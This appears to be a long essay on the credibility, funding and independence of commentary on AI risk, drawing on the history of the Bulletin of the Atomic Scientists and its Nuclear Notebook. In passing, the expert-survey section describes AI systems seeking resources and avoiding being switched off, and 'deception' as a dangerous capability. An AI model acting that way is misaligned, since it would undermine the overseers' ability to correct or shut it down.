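When AI developers are criticized for warning about their own work, the usual reply is that the Bulletin's founders also helped build what they warned about. In 2023, after the Bulletin had reported such criticism, an interviewer from the Columbia Journalism Review raised this point with Mecklin, then the Bulletin's editor. Mecklin said he didn't see the "discontinuity" and that the Bulletin's contributors had always held conflicting views. This was a sensible description of the magazine, but it mostly didn't answer the question about the founders.

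Unlike AI company leaders, the physicists had nothing to sell, and Rabinowitch did not stand to profit from writing that nuclear weapons were terrifying. Most of the founders also warned after they had stopped working on the bomb, whereas Dario Amodei warns about AI while running a company that builds it. Geoffrey Hinton is closer to the atomic scientists in this respect, because he left Google in 2023 to talk about AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on the company.

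But some of the physicists were insiders, and their profession benefited greatly from the bomb. The military paid for much research after 1945, and physicists who advised the government gained influence that few scientists had ever had. Some of the best-known critics of the arms race continued to work on weapons. Bethe argued publicly against building the hydrogen bomb in 1950 and then helped to develop it. Richard Garwin, who later became a leading expert on arms control, designed the device that the United States exploded in 1952 in the first full-scale test of a hydrogen bomb.

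In March 1968 Bethe and Garwin published a famous article against missile defense in Scientific American. They argued that an attacker could use decoys and other fairly cheap tricks to defeat the system the government was planning. As Benjamin Wilson argued in the Bulletin, both men were still working privately on such defenses, though Barton Bernstein's challenge leaves it unclear how much Bethe helped. Even on a generous reading, Bethe was advising on missile defense in private while criticizing it in public, and most of his readers didn't know.

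This doesn't make their article wrong. A cheap decoy works just as well if the physicist who describes it is also a consultant to the Pentagon, and Bethe and Garwin probably understood the weaknesses of missile defense because they had worked on it. But readers lacked a note about Bethe and Garwin's other work, which would have let them decide how much it mattered. An AI magazine could easily require such a note, listing employers, shares and any agreement that limits what the author can say. Disclosing these agreements would be unusual, but after the Kokotajlo affair it may be the most useful part of the note.

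Scientists didn't need to have built the bomb to have moral standing. Linus Pauling, who ran the most successful of the early scientists' petitions, had turned down a job on the Manhattan Project, and the army never cleared Einstein to work on it. People seem to have listened to Pauling partly because he kept going despite the personal consequences. The State Department refused him a passport in 1952, and a Senate subcommittee later threatened to hold him in contempt if he didn't name the people who had collected signatures for him. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is persuasive for much the same reason. An executive whose shares rise after a warning can't offer that kind of evidence, though he may be sincere.

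### Does taking sides cost scientists trust?

Scientists often worry that the public will stop believing them if they argue for a policy. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. In the mildest, the scientist only described a recent finding. In others he talked about the risks of climate change, discussed the pros and cons of policies or called for action in general. In the two strongest he recommended a specific policy, limiting emissions from coal power plants or building more nuclear plants.

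Only the call for more nuclear plants made people think the scientist was less credible. Recommending limits on coal did no detectable harm to the scientist's credibility, and none of the six posts changed how much people trusted climate scientists in general. So the policy a scientist advocates seems to matter more than the act of advocating. But one Facebook post by a stranger is very little exposure to advocacy, and the experiment couldn't show what happens after years of campaigning.

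Taking sides between political parties is riskier. Before the 2020 US election, the scientific journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden. The following summer, Floyd Zhang ran an experiment with 4,260 people, published in 2023 as *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Some read about the endorsement, and others read about the journal's new visual design. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted Nature much less. When Zhang offered articles about COVID vaccines, they were also more than a third less likely to ask for the one from Nature. Their trust in scientists in general fell slightly too.

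Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and Zhang found little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates. Nature therefore lost trust on one side and gained almost none on the other. That is a good argument for the Bulletin's promise to stay nonpartisan while advocating policies. The promise is becoming harder to keep on AI, because President Trump's hostility to international control has made a fairly ordinary arms-control proposal sound like a Democratic one.

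AI experts may also start with less public trust. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative but less politicized than general and climate science*, a 2025 study from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that Americans viewed AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists or scientists in general. A main reason was worry that AI scientists' work would have unintended consequences. Opinions were less divided by party than opinions about climate science. An AI researcher who warns about unintended consequences shares the public's worry, which could help. But this was a survey of attitudes, and there is little experimental evidence on how people react when an AI expert calls for a particular law, or on whether they care that the expert works for OpenAI. The Kotcher experiment would be cheap to repeat with an AI researcher and a different employer in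 each version.

### How far do AI researchers disagree?

In 1945, a physicist who described what an atomic bomb did to a city could speak for nearly all physicists, even though they disagreed about what to do next. AI researchers disagree about what will happen, so readers learn less from a scientist's name on a warning.

Two recent surveys give some idea of the range of expert opinion. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 56 percent of the 1,013 AI experts it surveyed in the United States thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the general public. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier development. These results are compatible, since someone can expect AI to do good on the whole and still want its makers to slow down. The surveys also reached different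 people two years apart, so they don't show that experts have changed their minds.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to look for the causes of the disagreement. The experts fell roughly into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence," the idea that AI systems with very different goals would find some of the same things useful, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas.

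Some of the optimists probably haven't read much about AI risk. But people who find an argument unconvincing early on have little reason to learn its vocabulary, so their ignorance could be a result of their skepticism as well as a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor know the arguments well and still reject many of them. The survey does show that being an expert in AI doesn't make someone an expert in AI risk. An editor who commissions a famous machine learning researcher may get a warning, or a reassurance, from someone who has thought about the subject only briefly.

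The most detailed recent survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which people give ratings and reasons anonymously, read what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers. Assuming companies and governments carried on as usual, the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The estimate for "dangerous capabilities," such as deception and weapons design, was 21.5 percent.

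These startling figures need careful reading. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale to something less tangible, such as democracy. A million deaths would be far worse than a $100 billion loss, and two experts who both answered 20 percent might have had quite different disasters in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also report averages, which hide how much individual answers differed. An average of 20 percent could mean that everyone said 20, or that most people said 5 and a few said 80. The Delphi method is meant to reduce disagreement caused by misunderstandings, so its results may suggest more agreement than there is in the field.

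An older survey gives better evidence of how much AI researchers disagree. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues got answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. On the main question, the median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 percent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of those who answered put the chance at 10 percent or more. These researchers had much the same training and evidence, yet many of their estimates differed by a factor of ten or more. The numbers themselves don't deserve great weight, but such a large spread is informative.

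The physicists' agreement was also less complete than it looks. They could measure the blast and heat of a bomb, but the harm from small doses of fallout was delayed, statistical and hard to observe. In February 1958 Pauling debated it on television with Edward Teller, a physicist who had led the push for the hydrogen bomb. Pauling thought fallout from tests would cause many birth defects and cancers around the world, while Teller thought the danger was negligible or might not exist. The risk of losing control of AI is much more like the risk from fallout than like the destruction of Hiroshima. Experts can study early incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach, but they still have to argue about how to extrapolate from them.

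### Who else should write?

Physicists could not have settled the argument over fallout without geneticists, who knew what radiation does to heredity, and physicians. Starting in 1958, a committee of scientists and citizens in St. Louis collected baby teeth and measured the strontium-90 in them. Louise Reiss, the physician who ran the survey in its early years, had not worked on the bomb. The results, published in Science in 1961, showed that strontium-90 in the teeth had risen sharply during the years of nuclear testing, and made the danger easy for any parent to understand.

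AI commentary needs a wider mix than that, because people use AI for nearly everything. No single profession covers even the risks listed in the Delphi study. The five that the experts thought most severe included cyberattacks, false information and the concentration of power, and the sectors they thought most vulnerable were information, finance and national security. A machine learning researcher can explain what a model can do, but a biologist is needed to judge whether its advice would really help someone make a pathogen, and an economist to judge what will happen to wages if it can do most office work.

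Some of the most useful knowledge is about institutions. The case for Grassley's bill depends on the fact that the main federal whistleblower law covers only government employees, which few people who train models would have reason to know. People who have regulated aircraft or reactors could say which safety rules companies tend to follow and which they learn to get around. Slovic, the psychologist who wrote with Lin about AI and nuclear war, also brought decades of research on how people misjudge danger.

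These specialists can't easily tell whether a claim about next year's models is realistic, and an article by a lawyer or an economist can go badly wrong if its author thinks AI has barely changed since 2024. The simplest remedy is to have an AI researcher co-write the article, or at least check the draft. For the reasons above, the researcher should preferably have worked with the best models recently and no longer depend on the company that makes them. There aren't many such people, and an editor would need to know them personally.

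## Who pays for the commentary, and can it stay independent?

Publications that use outside experts still have to pay their own staff, and readers cover little of the cost. The Bulletin's magazine brought in only 8 percent of the organization's revenue in the year to June 2025, according to its annual report. Most AI newsletters and magazines are free to read, so donors and companies, which usually have their own opinions about AI, pay for much of the commentary on it.

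People often talk about independence as if an outlet either had it or didn't, but there are at least four kinds:

- Independence from government: officials can't stop an article or punish the outlet for printing it.
- Independence from the industry covered: the companies that build the technology have no hold over the people who write about it.
- Independence from donors: people who give money don't decide what the articles conclude.
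- Independence from the cause: editors will print facts and arguments that embarrass the movement the outlet was founded to serve.

A publication can avoid one kind of financial pressure and still fail to criticize the organization that runs it. This might be true of a campaign group's magazine that refuses all corporate money, or of a company's blog that has no donors to please.

### How the Bulletin protects itself

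The Bulletin is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it has no owners who expect a profit and cannot legally support candidates for office. Its 2025 accounts don't list government money separately, but it has accepted some in the past. Kennette Benedict, who took over after the Bulletin nearly collapsed in 2005, told Mecklin that NATO gave one of the grants that helped rescue it. Thomas Pickering, a board member and former US ambassador to Russia, arranged the grant. NATO relies on nuclear weapons for its defense, so the Bulletin was taking money from an institution it covered. The risk to its independence was probably small, because the MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation, the Lounsbery Foundation and Benedict's friends and neighbors were also giving money.

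The Bulletin's November 2025 gathering raised more than $235,000. No frontier AI developer appears among the event's sponsors, though a Google vice president spoke there. The closest tie to the industry is through Jeffrey Lewis, who advises the Bulletin and tests models for Anthropic.

Staying independent of donors is harder, because the Bulletin depends on them. Of its $3.5 million in revenue in the 2025 financial year, 34 percent came from donors, 19 percent from foundations, and 23 percent as free goods and services. The University of Chicago, for example, has long provided free office space. Another 12 percent was money that donors had given earlier for particular purposes.

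Three arrangements are meant to keep this money from influencing the articles. The Bulletin has a published policy on editorial independence, and its editor-in-chief has the final say over content. In 2008, Benedict also split the old board in two to separate the people who oversee the finances from those who advise on articles and set the Doomsday Clock.

None of these safeguards is complete. The editor-in-chief reports to the chief executive, and the Bulletin's 2026 advertisement for the job included helping with fundraising as the chief executive directs. That is common at small nonprofits, but it means that the person who decides whether to print an awkward article about a donor may also have to help raise money from that donor. The two boards have separate members, but Jerry Brown, the executive chair of the Science and Security Board, and his wife were among the top sponsors of the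 2025 gathering. Benedict said she split the board partly to help with fundraising, so the change was not purely a defense against donors' influence.

The Bulletin and its funders have also long drawn on the same small circle of people. In the late 1980s Ruth Adams, a former editor of the Bulletin, ran the MacArthur Foundation's peace and security program. Victor Rabinowitch, the founding editor's son, was a vice president there and later chaired the Bulletin's board. Benedict succeeded Adams in 1991, recommended grants to the Bulletin, and later left to run it, with a promise of money from MacArthur's president. It is hard to say whether the foundation influenced the magazine or the magazine's friends influenced the foundation. The two mostly agreed, so the foundation had little need to pressure the editors.

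The Bulletin doesn't claim to be independent of its cause. Its advertisement gave the editor-in-chief final authority so that "all published content advances the Bulletin's mission." An editor could read that phrase narrowly and reject anything that makes disarmament look difficult or its heroes look bad. In practice the editors have been less strict, printing Boyer's argument that the founders' scare tactics had backfired and Wilson's attack on Bethe and Garwin.

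### A campaigner pays for reporting

Funding from groups that campaign on AI raises the hardest questions about the Bulletin's independence. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter and would soon publish the Statement on Superintelligence, announced a $315,975 grant to the Bulletin. The grant was for articles on how AI developers "gain influence and power in politics, information control, and military systems" (Future of Life Institute, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2025).

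The grant equals about 9 percent of the Bulletin's annual revenue, though the Bulletin may not have spent it all in one year. It is more than the magazine earns in a year and would cover an editor-in-chief's advertised salary for about two years. Losing such a donor would hurt the Bulletin but wouldn't force it to close.

The Bulletin told readers where the money came from. Its October newsletter, *The AI Power Trip* (2025), announced a year-long project of that name and said the institute had "generously supported" it. In December 2025 Mecklin, then the editor, mentioned "significant funding" from the institute for the project, including major investigations. Neither gave the amount, which is on the institute's website, or explained that the institute campaigns for laws on the subject the articles cover. Most regular readers probably know about the campaigning, but a student who arrives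 from a search engine may not.

The ordinary safeguards apply here, including the editor's final authority. Mecklin had also been interested in AI for years before the grant, so his interest didn't come from the institute. The Bulletin also publishes articles that don't promote the institute's priorities. The newsletter that announced the project led with an article by Jeremy Hsu in which economists and immigration experts warned that a new visa fee would harm American AI innovation. A donor that wants to slow AI down would have little reason to promote that concern. A year later the Bulletin published Slovic and Lin's argument that AI could help to start a nuclear war without superintelligence, which is what the institute most wants to ban. These are only two examples, and neither argues against the institute, but they are some evidence that the Bulletin hasn't sold its opinions.

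A skeptic could still object that the institute chose the subject. The grant was for articles on *how* developers gain power, so a reporter who found that their power was exaggerated would have found it awkward to tell the editor. The series might also be lopsided even if every article in it is accurate, because nobody paid for a matching series on the campaigners. A second objection is that the institute wants political influence. The Federation of American Scientists announced in *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* that the institute had given it $1.5 million for work on AI and global risk. The two best-known organizations that the atomic scientists founded have therefore both taken the institute's money, and both would be natural places to publish an investigation of it.

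Jaan Tallinn has a role at both the Bulletin and the institute, and the institute's leaders Anthony Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Max Tegmark had written for the Bulletin before the grant.

The skeptic could also compare two of the Future of Life Institute's web pages. In *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026), the institute announced $487,000 in July 2026 for a similar project at a London newsroom and promised that it "does not exercise editorial control over the initiative's reporting." Its page about the Bulletin, which is a year older, includes no such promise. This doesn't show that the institute had any control there, since it may simply have learned to add the sentence later. But the Bulletin could easily print the relevant clause of the grant agreement next to every article the grant paid for.

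I don't think any of this shows that the institute changed the wording of any article. But it almost certainly influenced which questions the Bulletin's reporters spent a year on, because that was the purpose of the grant. In December 2025 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) told readers that AI needed "independent voices" and that it could provide them. It has a good claim to be independent of the AI industry, but a weaker claim to be independent of the industry's opponents.

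### Who pays for AI journalism?

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a San Francisco nonprofit that pays for reporters, most of them early in their careers, to cover AI at established news organizations. Its fellows have worked at outlets including Time, Bloomberg, the Verge and NBC News. In October 2026 Tarbell promised to spend another $10 million on grants to newsrooms and reporting projects by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first grant was $480,000 for an NPR video podcast, and NPR is to get a separate $250,000 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

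Nearly all of Tarbell's own money comes from two sources. A public grants database, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists almost $26 million in grants since 2022, with 89 percent from Coefficient Giving and 8 percent from Tallinn. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, manages the giving of the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has long funded work on the dangers of AI.

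Both donors have funded journalism about companies that build frontier AI and have also invested in one. In 2021 Anthropic announced that Tallinn had led its first large funding round and that Moskovitz had taken part.

OpenAI funds journalism on a similar scale. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calls the company the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. The table compares the main sums.

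| Giver | Recipient | Amount | The giver's interest in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Tarbell Center | $23.1 million | Funds work on AI risk; Moskovitz invested in Anthropic |
| Jaan Tallinn | Tarbell Center | $2.1 million | Cofounded the Future of Life Institute; invested in Anthropic |
| Future of Life Institute | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | $487,000 | Campaigns for a ban on superintelligence |
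| Future of Life Institute | The Bulletin | $315,975 | Campaigns for a ban on superintelligence |
| Future of Life Institute | Tarbell Center | $150,000 | Campaigns for a ban on superintelligence |
| OpenAI | US newsrooms | $25 million in cash, plus one-off gifts | Builds frontier AI |

The best-known dispute over this money began in 2025, when a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. One of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI privately complained to NBC that Tarbell had paid the reporter and that the institute had helped fund Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

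OpenAI was right that readers should have been told from the start that a group in the story had indirectly helped pay its author. But the company objected to the funding and not to the reporting itself, which suggests that it had found no serious mistake. The institute it complained about is also a very small donor, providing about 0.6 percent of Tarbell's money. A stronger complaint would have been about Coefficient Giving, without which Tarbell could hardly survive in its present form.

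Conservative critics have made that complaint. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* examined Tarbell's donors. Ten months later, the same newspaper's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) tied organizations that warn about AI to Anthropic's allies. These critics suspect that frightening stories help Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company, at the expense of its rivals.

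Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, responded to such charges by saying that the fellows and their host newsrooms decide what to write and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles." People at Bloomberg, NBC and the Verge's parent company also told Tani that the fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. Coefficient Giving says it plays no part in coverage decisions. The fellows' work is better evidence of independence than these assurances. Tani, a media editor who is critical of the arrangement, noted that they had produced real scoops and had criticized Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

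It doesn't entirely answer the critics, because Tarbell chooses the fellows. Tarbell says it judges them on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment." But people who worry about superintelligence tend to think that people who don't worry have failed to understand AI, so a selection committee could apply these criteria honestly and still turn away most of the skeptics.

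Tani concluded that editors "may want to think twice" before accepting reporters paid by an organization with a point of view. Semafor, where Tani works, had taken a Tarbell fellow but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani then asked a media ethics expert for an opinion, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

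Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who has dealt with the fellows, thinks the critics underrate what newsrooms get. He wrote that Tarbell's reporters were less experienced than their senior colleagues but had usually read the research, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors. He was both a source for the reporters and a funder of their employer, and his comment accompanied a $10,000 donation he was recommending. He may well be right. Few newsrooms can afford to let a young reporter spend a year learning about AI, and a fellow who can read a technical paper is worth having even if a donor with opinions about AI pays the salary.

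### AI's own magazines

Transformer has less distance from donors than the fellows do. Tarbell's fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, describes it as an "in-house publication." A fellow's work at Bloomberg goes through a Bloomberg editor, but Transformer's editors have to keep donors from influencing coverage while working inside the organization that raises the money. They tell readers some of their core views about AI, which helps readers take those views into account.

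AI Frontiers depends on the Center for AI Safety, which has received millions of dollars from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. So two of the publications most like the Bulletin have been funded, directly or indirectly, by the same large donor. This more likely reflects how few rich people wanted to pay for commentary on AI risk before 2023 than a conspiracy. Either way, if Coefficient Giving changed its mind about AI or journalism, several outlets could shrink at once.

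The newsletters have simpler finances and more obvious conflicts of interest. Jack Clark doesn't need a donor to publish Import AI, and his stake in Anthropic is publicly known.

### When developers publish and pay

Frontier developers publish a lot of commentary about themselves, from risk reports to policy essays. This commentary is not independent of the industry, but it is still worth reading because the companies know things that nobody else does.

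It helps to compare what a company publishes alone with what it lets outsiders publish. METR needed the companies' cooperation for its work on the Hugging Face breach and on the pace of Anthropic's research, but it was still willing to criticize them. A company is most believable when it admits something that could cost it money, though it may have chosen the least embarrassing thing it could admit.

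OpenAI also pays for journalism at other news organizations, mostly to help them use AI. Its 2023 deal with the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, included $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for OpenAI's technology. The project passed money to 31 newsrooms, and a new two-year deal will reach more newsrooms and widen their access to ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a program of tools and training that begins at the journalism schools of the City University of New York and Northwestern.

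This money poses a different danger from Tarbell's. A local newsroom that has built its archive search and newsletters around ChatGPT has something to lose if it falls out with OpenAI, even though nobody is paying it to write kindly about the company. Its editors may also come to see OpenAI mainly as a helpful supplier. The newsrooms need the money more than they used to, partly because of AI. The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) explains that chatbots and search engines increasingly answer people's questions without sending them to news sites.

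Tofel, who once ran the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, would accept the money. He thinks a newsroom that bans some donors makes people wonder whether it could cover those donors fairly, and seems to endorse the donors it accepts. He still urges caution about OpenAI, and he discloses that two groups distributing its money have been his clients. He says Anthropic does not yet provide such funding.

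His argument works for a newspaper with hundreds of donors and subjects, but it is less convincing for an outlet that covers only AI, where one company could be both the largest donor and the subject of half the articles.

### Is AI harder than the bomb?

In its early decades, the Bulletin wrote mainly about a government. Contractors such as DuPont and General Electric helped make the weapons, but the state ordered and owned them. An editor who wanted to be independent of the bomb's makers could seek money from a foundation instead of the federal government. The MacArthur fortune came from insurance and the Carnegie fortune from steel, so neither foundation would have been richer if the United States had built more warheads.

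The private companies that AI reporting covers also employ many of the people best able to explain the technology, and they made some of the donors rich. Tallinn and Moskovitz hold investments that gain value if Anthropic does well. Moskovitz's original fortune comes from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also builds frontier models. Donors like these are often the most generous supporters of commentary on AI risk because they were close enough to the industry to start worrying early. A rule against donors with a stake in AI would exclude most of the people who have so far been willing to pay for it.

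The Future of Life Institute is a partial exception. Much of its wealth came from Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and it turned most of his gift into an endowment, according to *Future of Life Institute*, a profile by the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch. The endowment makes the institute less dependent on AI companies and current donors. It also makes the institute a stronger campaigner, so an editor who takes its money becomes more independent of the industry but more closely tied to the institute's cause.

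The atomic scientists faced a greater threat in one respect, because the government could classify their facts, investigate their pasts and, in the case of Scientific American, burn copies of the magazine. When OpenAI disliked an NBC story, it complained and got a line of disclosure. AI companies also compete with one another, so an outlet that has to be polite to one can still investigate the others, and money from Anthropic's investors and from OpenAI creates opposing pressures. Time and Vox Media, which have both hosted Tarbell fellows, signed deals in 2024 to license their articles to OpenAI. Having both kinds of patron is messy, but probably safer than relying on only one.

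On balance, it is harder for an AI magazine than it was for the Bulletin to stay independent of industry and donors, but easier, at least in the United States, to stay independent of the government. The Bulletin found it difficult in 1945 to stay independent of its own cause, and this is no easier for an AI magazine whose backers fear extinction.

### Questions to ask of any outlet

A reader can't sit in on meetings between an editor and a donor, but most of the useful questions have public answers.

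1. How much did the donor give? "Generous support" could mean $5,000 or $5 million. For the Bulletin's AI project, a reader has to go to the donor's website to find out.
2. What would happen if the largest donor left? The Bulletin could survive without the Future of Life Institute. Tarbell would have to find a replacement for 89 percent of its past funding.
3. Is the disclosure on the article itself, from the first day? A list of donors on another page doesn't help someone who arrives from a link, and NBC's disclosure came only after a complaint.
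4. Who can fire the editor, and does that person also raise the money?
5. Did the donor pay for a subject or for the outlet as a whole? A general grant leaves the editors free to pick the questions. A grant for one subject may produce excellent articles, but the reader should ask who would pay for the opposite ones.
6. Has the outlet published anything that its donors or founders would have hated? This is the most informative of the six and the slowest to answer, because a new magazine may not have had the chance. The Bulletin took four decades to print Boyer's criticism of its founders' campaign.

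## What does an institution that lasts provide, and can one keep pace with AI?

A magazine that lasts has time to publish criticism of its own founders. The Bulletin was forty years old before it printed Boyer's attack on the scientists who started it. Readers can also search an old magazine's archive and compare its warnings with what happened. In 1978, for instance, the Bulletin ran the cover story "Is Mankind Warming the Earth?" Editors build up skill and contacts over time. John Mecklin, who joined in 2011 and was editor-in-chief from 2014 until 2026, found that he could phone or email almost any major scientist and get an answer. When a crisis comes, as in Iran in June 2025, people already know the magazine's name. A long-running magazine can also collect the same data for decades.

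### How the Bulletin nearly lost all this

Kennette Benedict took over the Bulletin in October 2005. While waiting for grants she had lined up, she realized that she might not be able to pay the staff the next month. She told a former colleague that she needed about $30,000. He told her to call ten friends, ask each for $3,000 and finish within a week, and he pledged the first $3,000 himself. Benedict told Mecklin that the plan worked. The Bulletin, then 60 years old, had depended for its survival on about $30,000, which is less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue.

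The Bulletin saved money by dropping print but lost most of its editors. Cathy Cranston, who chaired the board and had been publisher of the Harvard Business Review, wanted to get out of "the manufacturing and shipping business." The editors cared about print and left one by one, and for about three weeks there was no editor. A reader complained in a blog post, *The Bulletin's Slow Decline* (2008), that the magazine had skipped its January/February issue without telling anyone. The staff was still tiny in 2011, when the Fukushima nuclear accident called for a special issue. Benedict and the office coordinator wrote articles for the Bulletin, and so did nearly half the board.

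Benedict also changed the subject matter. Nuclear weapons had faded from politics after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and she thought the magazine had drifted into human rights, regional conflicts and much else. She brought it back to science and security, and in 2007 added climate change and other technologies to the concerns behind the Doomsday Clock. Some board members and the Chicago Tribune thought this would dilute the message, and the board was still arguing about it when Mecklin arrived. Mecklin says the website now has 15 to 20 times as many readers as it did then, though free access probably helped at least as much as the new subjects.

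The Bulletin lasted by replacing its editors, format, board structure and part of its subject matter, but it kept its name, archive, the Doomsday Clock and one dry statistical column.

### The Nuclear Notebook

That column began as a way to update a set of reference books. In the early 1980s, researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, noticed that the public had no reliable source for basic facts about US nuclear weapons, so they started compiling the books. Robert Norris and William Arkin launched the column, called the Nuclear Notebook, in May 1987. At first it had one page of text and one of charts, while the 2026 edition on China is 30 pages long.

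Hans Kristensen joined in 2001 and now writes it with Matt Korda and two other colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which took over support of the project in 2010. Norris and Kristensen, the two longest-serving authors, call continuity and institutional memory "essential" for developing sources and knowing where to look in *Counting nuclear warheads in the public interest* (2015). They say they had often missed a deadline but never an issue. Much of this continuity comes from the researchers rather than the Bulletin, since the same people carried the work from one nonprofit to another.

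They use three kinds of open source:

- material from governments, such as budgets, declassified documents, military parades and data exchanged under treaties
- news reports, think tank studies and industry publications
- commercial satellite images

Norris, Kristensen and their colleagues check each data point against several sources and, where they can, talk privately with officials. They have also filed thousands of requests under the US Freedom of Information Act.

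In a commentary for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Kristensen and Korda explain how every kind of source can mislead. A military agency may exaggerate a rival's arsenal to get more funding, and a country may camouflage its bases. Journalists copy each other, so a false claim that a Chinese submarine carried 16 new missiles, when it carried 12 older ones, spread to think tank reports. Kristensen and Korda also reject the popular shortcut of dividing a country's plutonium and enriched uranium by the amount one bomb needs, because countries keep some material in reserve. The shortcut gives Israel 200 to 400 warheads, but they estimate fewer than 100.

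The US government has sometimes published the size of its nuclear stockpile, which allows a direct check of the estimates. In May 2010 it announced 5,113 warheads, when Norris and Kristensen had just drafted an estimate of 5,100. In October 2021 it announced 3,750, and their team had estimated 3,800, according to FAS's *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency*. The second result is less impressive because the government had released a figure of 3,822 for 2017, and simply repeating that figure would have been off by only 72. The team also admitted that it had put the number of retired warheads waiting for dismantlement at 1,750 when there were about 2,000, because it had wrongly assumed that the government was still taking apart around 300 a year. Both checks involve the most open nuclear power, so they are weak evidence about the estimates for secretive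 ones.

### How to count 620 Chinese warheads

China has never said how many nuclear weapons it has. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that it has about 620. They count the launchers of each type, judge how many have a nuclear role, and multiply by the number of warheads each missile probably carries. The figures below come from their table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), with some rows combined.

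| Weapon | Launchers | Main assumption | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-26 intermediate-range missile | 300 | A third have a nuclear role | 100 |
| DF-5 long-range missile, three versions | 23 | Twelve carry up to five warheads, the others one | 71 |
| DF-31A and AG long-range missile | 104 | One warhead each | 104 |
| DF-31B long-range missile, in new silos | 320 | China has made about half the warheads it will need | 150 |
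| DF-41 mobile long-range missile | 28 | Up to three warheads each | 84 |
| JL-3 missile on six submarines | 72 | One warhead each | 72 |
| H-6N bomber | 20 | The air force has recently regained a nuclear role | 20 |
| Weapons not yet in service | – | China is making warheads ahead of time | 19 |
| Total | | | 620 |

The new silos raise the most doubt. The Pentagon reports that China's stockpile is in the low 600s and that China has probably loaded more than 100 silos. Kristensen and colleagues studied images from several satellite companies and saw no widespread loading, although it could have happened unseen. They could match the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, so they did. Without those warheads, the total would be about 460.

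They are open about this, but it means that 620 is close to the Pentagon's own figure, with a plausible account of where the warheads might be. It is therefore not an independent check on the Pentagon. In the same article they warn of an "echo chamber" in which reports build on each other's estimates, and the warning applies here too.

They express uncertainty mostly in words and notes to the table. They are most confident about the United States, Britain and France, then Russia, then China, and least confident about Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea. A range would be more useful than a single total, because many people who quote 620 will never see the notes.

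Counting warheads can also get harder with time. Russia has released no data under New START, its last arms treaty with the United States, since September 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In March, US Strategic Command published its own estimate of about 4,600 Russian warheads, the first such American disclosure in more than three decades. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) then raised their estimate of shorter-range weapons in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, bringing their total to about 4,400. They expect confidence in all such estimates to fall without treaty data.

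The long record helps readers judge forecasts, including the authors' own. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but two decades after that date the Notebook's estimate was still only about 250. With such failures in mind, Kristensen and Korda were skeptical in their SIPRI commentary of American claims that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade. Those claims proved too low, as the Pentagon's estimate rose from the low 200s in its 2020 report to over 400 in its 2022 report. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon has judged China's growth badly, and quotes a US commander who said that China had "outpaced every previous estimate." A reader who knew only one of these periods would wrongly conclude that US forecasts of China's arsenal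 err in only one direction.

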